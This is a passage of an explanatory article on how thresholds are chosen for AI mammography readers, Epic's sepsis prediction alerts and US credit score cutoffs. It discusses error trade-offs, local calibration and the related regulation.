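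The vendor had advised recalibrating Mia before GEMINI began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used the older thresholds. It also paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study. A programme can do that for seven months, but a permanent service will eventually have to upgrade its machines.

GEMINI compared 17 ways of using the AI, most of them simulated. The main one would have found 10.4% more cancers and cut the reading workload by up to 31%, with almost the same recall rate. Others saved more work or recalled fewer women. De Vries and colleagues suggest that each site could choose according to its priorities. That would suit a site with a severe staff shortage, but women in neighbouring areas could then face different risks of a missed cancer because their sites had different priorities. A national body could at least limit the choice to options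 whose error rates it considers acceptable.

### Readers who overrule the AI

When people review the AI's flags, its threshold only partly determines which women are recalled. Warren and colleagues tested this with past images from 45,602 women at two London centres. Google's AI replaced the second reader, and 22 professionals working in pairs handled arbitration. The final recall rate was 3.9% with the AI and 4.2% with two human readers, even though the AI had flagged many more women.

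The reviewers dismissed most of the false positives, but they also dismissed many early cancers. Before arbitration, at least one of the two readers (the AI or the first human) had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had interval cancers. After arbitration, 8.8% were still marked for recall. With two human readers, the share fell from 15.4% to 5.9%. In total, reviewers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it by the next screening round.

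Lowering the AI's threshold may therefore find few extra cancers if reviewers keep to their old standard, and it creates more work. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall. The AI still saved time overall because it halved the number of first and second readings. A programme that wants to catch more early cancers has to adjust the AI and also persuade its reviewers to recall more women.

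### One reader or two in Sweden

A threshold can also determine how many radiologists read a mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, an AI system from ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists made every recall decision, but they were instructed to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

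The figures on recalls and workload come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
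| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless.

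The threshold was easier to get right here than in Grampian. A radiologist still looked at the images of a woman who scored 9, and could find her cancer despite the low score. All the images also came from one model of X-ray machine.

The vendor supplied Transpara's scale, calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, and the researchers decided how to use it. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists the regional authority, Region Skåne, as the responsible party and gives a planned high-risk group of about 10%. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) states that Kristina Lång and Aldana Rosso designed the trial with input from two colleagues. It also reports that cancer becomes much more common at a score of 10, and that in earlier studies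 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers had that score.

Results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show what the cut at 10 meant.

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of women scored 10, rather than the intended 10%, so even in this successful trial the vendor's scale did not quite fit the local population. Women who scored 8 or 9 had cancer found nearly as often as women in the standard group (5.1 per 1,000), all of whom had two readers. If that level of risk justifies a second reader in ordinary screening, there is a case for giving these women one too. Doing so would have reduced the saving in readings from 44% to about 37%. But the AI's marks may already provide much of the benefit of a second reader, and nobody knows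 how many more cancers another radiologist would have found.

The designers also had to decide how many extra misses they would tolerate in return for less work, and they set the limit at a 20% rise in interval cancers. At that limit, the AI group would have had about 19 more interval cancers while saving some 48,000 readings, or one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which makes it one for every 52 hours saved. The AI group actually had fewer interval cancers, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its 20% limit.

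### Recall rates in different programmes

The standard screening results in these studies suggest that programmes had different tolerances for error before AI arrived.

| Programme | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Sweden, 2021–22 | 1.9% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| St. Gallen, 2022–23 | 3.1% | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Five English services, mostly 2015–16 | 4.0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
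| Grampian, 2016–19 | 5.0% | 8.0 | 6.2 |

St. Gallen recalled about 60% more women than southwest Sweden and found cancer about equally often. Its readers may be more worried about missing cancers, or the Swedish readers may be more accurate. Recall rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

Some of the differences have good explanations. Sweden invites women from age 40 and screens them every 18 months to two years. The UK starts at 50 and screens every three years, so more cancers develop between rounds, and a missed one can grow for longer before the next screening. This gives British readers a reason to recall women more readily.

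It doesn't explain differences within England. Among the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, recall rates ranged from 3.2% to 4.9%. The service with the highest rate found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the one with the lowest found 8.5, or about 47 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The difference in cancers could easily be due to chance. If an AI's recall rate has to stay close to the local first reader's, as in the London study, the AI will reproduce these local habits whether or not anyone has justified them.

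The safeguards differ too. The UK standard protects women from too many recalls, while the MASAI team checked that the recall rate did not fall below the clinic's previous average of 2.1%, because a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers. A programme that uses AI needs both checks, because with only an upper limit, the Philips machine in St. Gallen would have looked like the best of the three.

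### Where UK policy stands

The UK National Screening Committee decided against AI in breast screening after a review by Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022), *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*. One weakness in the evidence was that no study of AI working alone had fixed its threshold in advance. Researchers had picked thresholds that suited their data and then reported the AI's performance on that same data. The Grampian results show how different the outcome can be when the threshold is set elsewhere.

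The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that the committee still did not recommend AI for the programme in March 2026. The NHS programme requires two human readers, so replacing one with AI would mean changing both national rules and the programme's computer systems.

A larger British trial, EDITH, is meant to compare several AI tools across 30 sites, as HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports. Its organisers will have to decide how to set the thresholds. If each tool runs at its vendor's preset value, one could appear to find the most cancers only because its vendor chose a low threshold. Setting every tool to the same recall rate at each site would make the comparison fairer, but someone would have to choose that rate.

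## Sepsis alerts set by hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many US hospitals therefore use software to detect sepsis early. Perhaps the most widely used is the Epic sepsis model, from the electronic health record company Epic Systems.

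The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the threshold, staff see an alert that the patient may have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital can't calculate the threshold directly from how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm. It also has to check what happened to its own patients at each score.

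Hospitals choose their own alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model, whereas clinics can't change the threshold of IDx-DR. "Each organization chooses the threshold score that determines when alerts appear," Epic told Becker's Hospital Review. The company recommended a starting score of 6 for version 1, released in 2018, and 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, released in 2022. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

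### A score of 6 in Michigan and Houston

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on their own hospital's patients. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, with a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. These figures imply that, of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 180 had an alert but only 22 of them involved sepsis, and the model missed another 44 sepsis cases.

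Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. He thought that definition was too imprecise to matter to patients or hospitals.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, also with the threshold at 6. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, these figures were 41.5% and 31.4%.

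The six-hour figures are more useful to a doctor, because an alert is supposed to give warning. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Even the 14.7% figure overstates how many cases the model caught in time, because it leaves out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. If those patients count as misses, the model caught 550 of 5,433 cases in time, or 10%.

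Other hospitals have had mixed results. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a systematic review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average area under the ROC curve was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

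### Why hospitals need different thresholds

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it performed better than version 1 at all four. They also calculated the threshold each health system would need for a sensitivity of 60%. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

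| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan would miss more than 40% of the cases the model could score if it copied Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false positives if it copied Michigan's threshold of 14. All four hospital systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so retraining does not remove the need for a local threshold. Retraining probably adds to that need, because a score of 29 then means different things in different hospitals.

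The patients differ too. Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral centres, where people are often very ill for other reasons and sepsis tends to develop later in the stay. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that people already have when they arrive. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which found that version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

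MetroHealth had the highest specificity of the four, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

The same threshold can even give very different error rates within a single hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 without local retraining at three Boston-area hospitals, using a threshold of 25. Sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% among patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% among those over 69. The model missed about two thirds of the younger patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without it. A hospital could set a lower threshold for younger patients, but the study had only 54 sepsis cases in that group, too few to determine what the threshold should be.

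Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to staff. They used Youden's index to choose a threshold for 198,494 hospital visits, most of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The resulting threshold of 9 had a sensitivity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 11%, and flagged 21% of visits. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the same method gave a threshold of 18, which had a sensitivity of 69% and a positive predictive value of 20%, and flagged 36% of them.

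Sepsis occurred in about 3% of all visits and 10% of admissions from the emergency department, so the index in effect gives a miss 33 times the weight of a false positive across all visits and 9 times the weight among those admissions.

### Faults that no threshold can repair

Version 2 can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. In Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model flagged there from 60% to 42%. Faster blood tests would help these patients, but lowering the threshold would not, because they have no usable score to compare with it. The missing alerts may matter less than these figures suggest, since some of these patients are probably so ill on arrival that staff don't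 need an alert.

Alerts come late partly because of the threshold. As Epic has pointed out, a lower threshold gives earlier alerts. But version 1 also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, so the score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the area under version 1's ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment. At 0.47, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance, and changing the threshold only changes how many people it flags. Version 2 performed much better. In the four health systems, its area was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

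At Mass General Brigham, at least half of version 2's alerts were false even when the threshold was set so high that few patients reached it (its positive predictive value never rose above 50%). Dutta and colleagues found that using the model did more good than harm only if false positives do little damage. The alert is therefore better suited to prompting a quick bedside check than to starting antibiotics.

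The hospital also has to decide what counts as sepsis. Mass General Brigham had 5,832 cases under the definition used to train the model, 3,881 under the one used for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting. A hospital that wants to improve its quality scores could set a different threshold from one that wants to predict the cases its researchers count.

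### Alert fatigue

Staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. Lowering the alert threshold can therefore cause staff to catch fewer sepsis cases, even though the system flags more of them.

The number of false alerts depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each patient once and found six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what staff experience, they found 24. In the four health systems, Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

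Hospitals often mute the alert for a few hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they note that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. After an early false alarm, the mute can block a later alert that would have come just before the sepsis. In their data, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission, so an eight-hour mute at the start covers much of the time when an alert is most useful. Because the length of the mute affects missed cases just as the threshold does, a hospital should test the two together.

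Alerts that often give false alarms may still save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. They warn that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which makes the death rate look better.

### Letting clinicians choose

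*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that lets clinical teams choose their own threshold. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, with an alert that suggests a palliative care consultation. In this example, 205 of 930 patients have the outcome over ten months.

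If the clinicians will accept two alerts per true case, the threshold is 0.586. The model then raises 72 alerts, or about seven a month, and finds 39 of the 205 patients. If they will accept three, the threshold drops to 0.182, and the model raises 520 alerts and finds 162 patients. Accepting one more alert per true case therefore cuts the number of missed patients from 166 to 43. The extra alerts include 325 false positives and 123 true cases, or 2.6 false positives for each extra patient found. Clinicians who saw only the alerts per case might choose two without realising how many more patients the model would miss, so it helps that the team also shows them the sensitivity.

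The right choice depends on what happens after an alert. Clinicians may prefer seven alerts a month if each one goes straight to a scarce specialist, but they may accept about 50 if the patient's own doctors check them first. Before anyone acts on the alerts, the hospital runs the model silently on current patients, and the clinicians decide whether it performs well enough to use.

This method suits sepsis because hospitals eventually diagnose most of the cases that the model misses. A hospital can count these misses within months, whereas a bowel screening programme may wait years to learn about its own. The hospital will still overlook some, because the usual definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, which excludes untreated patients.

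Clinicians are an obvious group to ask about the alert threshold because they know the workload and the treatment, but they also have a stake in the answer. A nurse deals with every false alarm in person and may never hear about a patient whose alert didn't appear, so clinicians would probably prefer a higher threshold. For patients, a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm may mean a blood test or unnecessary antibiotics, and may take a nurse away from another patient.

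None of these studies describes a hospital that asked patients where to set the alert threshold. The Toronto team recommends involving "diverse stakeholders" in the choice so that it affects end users fairly, but the end users are the clinicians who receive the alerts. Someone arriving with sepsis is too ill to discuss thresholds, so hospitals would have to involve patients beforehand, for example by including patient representatives in the group that reviews the options.

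### How many alerts staff can act on

Chan and colleagues' example of a service with too few places also applies to a hospital with too little staff time. Suppose staff try to review 60% of the patients the system flags and 10% of the others, and if they run out of time, which of these patients they see is again random. The table shows how many of the reviewed patients would be expected to need review, for a group of 100 patients whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

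| Patients flagged | Reviews staff try to do | Needed reviews, with time for 10 | Needed reviews, with time for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| 80 | 50 | 5.8 | 23.2 |

If the hospital has time for 40 reviews, it should flag 60 patients. If it flags only 30, staff have time left over while patients who need a review go without. If it has time for only ten reviews, it should flag about 30 patients, because beyond that point lower-risk patients start to take places from higher-risk ones. The two cases differ only in staffing, since the model's accuracy and the harm of each error are the same.

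On a real ward, staff would try to see the sickest patients first. Chan and colleagues report that their approach still works well when patients with high scores get priority. Capacity can change which model a hospital should buy. In their simulation, based on data from eight New York hospitals, a sepsis model with an area under the curve of 0.806 did up to 22.8% more good than one with 0.826 when each was set to its best threshold.

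This suggests that a hospital with fewer nurses at night should consider a different threshold at night. That policy would be uncomfortable because a patient's chance of an alert would depend on the hour. But under a threshold that ignores staffing, night patients still don't get equal care if nobody has time to answer the alerts. Managers who set staffing levels should see the same figures as clinicians.

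### What US rules require

For now, US rules give hospitals a right to some of the information they need to choose a threshold. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies electronic health record software. Its rules on predictive tools cover any technology that learns from data to make predictions or recommendations, whatever its risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These include its intended use, the data it learned from, its known risks, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

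Both duties are about to end under a final rule that ONC published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the whole package, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI, should save $1.55 billion. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC said when it proposed the change that nobody had demonstrated the clinical usefulness of these disclosures, and it also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

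ONC has a point about usefulness, at least for thresholds, because a national sensitivity figure would have done little to help Michigan and Emory decide where to set their alerts. But a hospital with no data analysts may have no other information to rely on, and it needs to know at least whether the developer tested the tool on patients like its own. Developers can still share this information voluntarily. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic gives its customers details of how it developed version 2.

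The FDA's position is less clear. In 2016, Congress decided that software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains how the FDA revised its guidance on interpreting these criteria on 6 January 2026.

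The previous version of the guidance said that software for time-critical decisions would automatically count as a device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of this language but left it in at least one place, possibly by mistake. The CITI Program, which provides research training, reads the new guidance as still treating time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts as devices. That reading seems safer for a developer, but the FDA should settle the question. If sepsis alerts are devices, the agency could ask developers to show how the alerts perform across the thresholds that hospitals are likely to use. If they aren't, no one outside a hospital may ever check the threshold it sets.

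Patients would learn little from either approach. ONC's disclosures go to the software's users, so a patient in Houston would not have learned from them that the alert was set at 6 or how many cases it missed there.

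## Credit cutoffs set by US lenders

Refusing a loan mainly protects the US lender, whereas hospitals use sepsis alerts to help the patients who trigger them. The lender also usually chooses the cutoff, although mortgage insurers, mortgage buyers and the courts can limit its choice.

Unlike a sepsis score, a credit score falls as the risk rises, in this case the risk of default. The best-known kind, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850. Lenders approve people at or above the cutoff and refuse those below it. They are screening for default, so a false positive is someone they refuse who would have repaid, and a false negative is someone they approve who defaults.

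### The profit rule

Suppose a loan earns the lender $300 if the borrower repays and loses $2,700 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 300 − p × 2,700 = 300 − 3,000p.

This is positive when p is below 10%. The rule is the cost formula with a cost ratio of 9, and the lender bears both costs.

The table applies the rule to 1,000 applicants in five groups of 200.

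| Chance of default | Expected profit per loan | Profit on the group | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $240 | $48,000 | 196 | 4 |
| 5% | $150 | $30,000 | 190 | 10 |
| 8% | $60 | $12,000 | 184 | 16 |
| 12% | −$60 | −$12,000 | 176 | 24 |
| 20% | −$300 | −$60,000 | 160 | 40 |

The lender makes the most money by approving the first three groups and refusing the other two. Of the 400 people it refuses, 336 would have repaid. These refusals can occur even with a good model, because at a cost ratio of 9 the lender loses less by turning away several good borrowers than by accepting one who defaults.

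To turn the 10% into a score, the lender needs to know how often people with each score default. Score developers provide this information, often as odds, but leave the cutoff to the lender. Lenders that agree on the odds can still choose different cutoffs because they earn different amounts on repaid loans. On a hypothetical scale, people with a score of 640 have odds of nine repayers to one defaulter, and every 40 points doubles the odds. The lender in the example would set its cutoff at 640. A lender that loses as much on a default but earns only $150 on a repaid loan needs odds of 18 to 1 and a cutoff of 680. One that earns $600 needs only 4.5 to 1 and can set its cutoff at 600.

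The $600 lender shows that lenders can charge people more instead of refusing them. But higher interest makes loans harder to repay, and it may deter safe borrowers more than risky ones. Stiglitz and Weiss used these effects in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981) to explain why lenders may refuse people who are willing to pay a higher rate.

Like England's bowel screening programme, lenders see only some of their errors. They learn which approved applicants default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so a lender may never find out that its cutoff is needlessly strict.

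### What the applicant stands to lose

The profit rule leaves out the loss to a person who would have repaid but could not get the loan. It also leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower. Write H for what the loan is worth to a borrower who repays it, after interest, and D for the harm of a default to the borrower. Counting both sides, the loan is worth making when

(1 − p) × (300 + H) > p × (2,700 + D).

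If H is $200 and D is zero, the break-even chance of default rises from 10% to about 16%, and the lender should approve the group with a 12% risk. If a default also does the borrower $1,800 of harm, the break-even point falls back to 10%. If the harm is any greater, the lender's own cutoff is too lenient.

Taking applicants' interests into account does not always mean lending to more of them, because whether a loan helps depends on what they would do with the money, where else they could borrow, and what happens to them if they fall behind. A family that loses its home after a default may wish the lender had said no. Lenders have little financial reason to study how loans affect applicants, except where the effects also change profits.

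In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how a borrower's credit score changes after a loan. In their simulation, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score whenever the chance of default is below one in three. A lender that accepts at most a 10% chance of default would refuse many people whose scores would, on average, have improved.

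### The Federal Housing Administration's minimums

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages, so it, rather than the lender, bears most of the loss if a borrower defaults. In 2010 it set its first absolute minimum credit score, which made borrowers with scores below 500 ineligible, according to HUD's *Federal Housing Administration Risk Management Initiatives* (2010). Those with scores from 500 to 579 could borrow at most 90% of the home's value, while those at 580 or above could typically borrow 96.5%. On a $200,000 home, someone with a score of 579 therefore needs a $20,000 down payment, and someone with 580 needs $7,000.

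The two steps make sense under the profit rule. A larger down payment reduces the loss from a default, so the lender can accept a higher chance of default. If it cut the loss in the earlier example from $2,700 to $1,700, the break-even point would rise from 10% to 15%.

HUD acted because the FHA's insurance fund had fallen below the 2% capital reserve that the law requires. The agency's share of the mortgage market had also grown from 3% in 2007 to about 30%, as private lenders retreated. Some commenters wanted a higher minimum credit score, most often between 580 and 625, and others wanted none. HUD replied that setting the minimum too high would undermine its mission to expand home ownership, and setting it too low would fail to rebuild the fund. It also listed "the value of the homeownership opportunity denied to the excluded borrowers" as a cost.

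HUD explained its cutoffs more fully than most private lenders do, but its explanation only partly accounts for the numbers. HUD reported that the FHA had few borrowers with scores below 500 and that they performed very poorly, and that loans to borrowers below 580 did significantly worse than the rest. Both are good reasons to be more careful with low scores, but not reasons to set the minimum at 500 instead of 520. The notice has no table comparing defaults and exclusions at different minimums.

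Under HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 10-29*, which told lenders about the new rules, people without a conventional credit history can still get maximum financing if they meet separate underwriting guidance, so a missing score is not treated as a bad one.

The 500 and 580 minimums still apply in 2026, according to *What Credit Score Do You Need for an FHA Loan?* by the mortgage lender Lower. But the FHA only insures loans, and lenders can add stricter rules, called overlays. FCM TPO's January 2026 rule sheet, *FHA Overlays* (2026), generally requires a score of at least 580 from all borrowers. Newrez, which buys loans from other lenders, lowered its minimum for one FHA product from 640 to 580 that month (*Announcement 2026-002 FHA Overlay Updates*, 2026). Someone with a score of 550 may therefore qualify for FHA insurance but struggle to find a lender.

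Lenders refuse some loans that the government will insure because they still have the expense of dealing with borrowers who fall behind, and because the FHA can stop a lender from making insured loans if too many of them default early. In 2010, many commenters warned HUD that a minimum credit score of 500 would change little because most lenders already required more, commonly 620.

### Fannie Mae drops its 620

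Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, which lets them pass on much of the risk and make new loans with the money. Its requirements therefore influence whom lenders approve. For years it required a credit score of at least 620 for loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter, its automated underwriting system. If there was more than one borrower, the minimum applied to an average of their scores. Fannie Mae removed this minimum for new applications from 16 November 2025, according to its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac, the other large mortgage buyer, had made a similar change earlier that year.

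Fannie Mae still refuses risky loans. According to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), a "minimum credit risk standard" inside the system replaced the 620 cutoff. The system assesses borrowers' credit history and other information in the loan application. Fannie Mae lists the factors, but neither document gives the maximum level of risk the system accepts.

The new approach probably identifies good borrowers better. Someone with a score of 610, large savings and few debts may well be safer than someone with 630 and neither advantage, but under the old cutoff of 620, the first person would have been refused before anyone considered the rest of the application. However, the old cutoff was public, so applicants knew what score to aim for and critics could ask whether it was too high. Fannie Mae can now tighten or loosen its standard without changing a public number.

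Loans that people assess without Desktop Underwriter still have minimum credit scores. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* list revised requirements for these loans from 22 February 2027. Other loan buyers also influence the cutoffs. Pennymac told lenders in *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates* that it would follow Fannie Mae in removing the 620 minimum, with some exceptions.

New scoring models make the remaining minimums harder to interpret. In September 2026, Fannie Mae let all its approved lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO's older score. HUD announced in *Federal Housing Administration joins Fannie and Freddie in implementing VantageScore 4.0* that the FHA would permit it too, along with the newer FICO 10T. A score of 580 may not indicate the same risk under each model, just as a mammogram score of 30 meant different things on different X-ray machines. A lender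 that changes models but keeps the same minimum could accidentally become stricter or more lenient. In 2010, HUD declined to set equivalent ranges for other scores because it wanted more analysis first.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors care about credit models because bad lending can cause a bank to fail. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the main guidance on such models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice for building, testing and monitoring models. For example, it recommends that banks compare predictions with what later happened, and consider recalibrating a model when the two differ. It also recommends that banks check models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

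None of this specifies where a bank should set its cutoff. The guidance refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds" and leaves the bank to set them. It describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses and errors in financial statements. That definition covers the profit a bank loses by refusing someone who would have repaid, but not the applicant's loss.

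The guidance is also limited in force and scope. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many mortgage lenders are not banks. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It excludes generative AI, as well as deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bare rule such as "refuse anyone below 620" might be excluded, but that would be hard to argue for a cutoff the bank derived from default data.

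The agencies also withdrew older documents, including the 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Fannie Mae has partly moved in the other direction. In April 2026 it issued a framework for governing AI use by the lenders that sell it loans, and it updated the framework in October.

### When a neutral cutoff discriminates

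The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. A lender that sets a higher cutoff for black applicants because they are black clearly breaks the Act. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised claims of disparate impact, where a rule that applies equally to everyone can be unlawful if it excludes far more people from one group and the lender can't justify it.

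A dispute about a cutoff would have gone through three steps. The challenger first had to show that the cutoff excluded a disproportionate share of a protected group. The lender then had to show that the cutoff served a legitimate business need, which it could normally do with evidence that people below the cutoff default more often. The challenger could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a policy that would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity. That policy could use another cutoff, another model or extra information such as rent payments.

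Under the profit rule, such alternatives should often cost the lender little. In the earlier example, a borrower with an 11% chance of default costs the lender only $30 on average, while a borrower with a 2% chance earns it $240. Moving the cutoff slightly past the break-even point therefore hardly affects profits, but it could help many people if applicants from the excluded group tend to miss the cutoff narrowly. Whether an alternative that slightly reduces profit still meets the lender's need "as well" is a legal question, and lenders could reasonably object to a series of small losses.

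Better models may avoid even that loss. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that, for simple scoring models, either finds a less discriminatory model with acceptable error rates or proves that none exists. A lender could use it before anyone sues. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) caution in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model may look fairer and equally accurate on past applicants but not be so on new ones. They conclude that the legal definition of an alternative can't rest on numbers alone and must also depend on what it was reasonable for the lender to do.

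### The rollback of Regulation B

Lenders now face less legal pressure to look for alternatives. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a rule that removed the disparate-impact test. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*).

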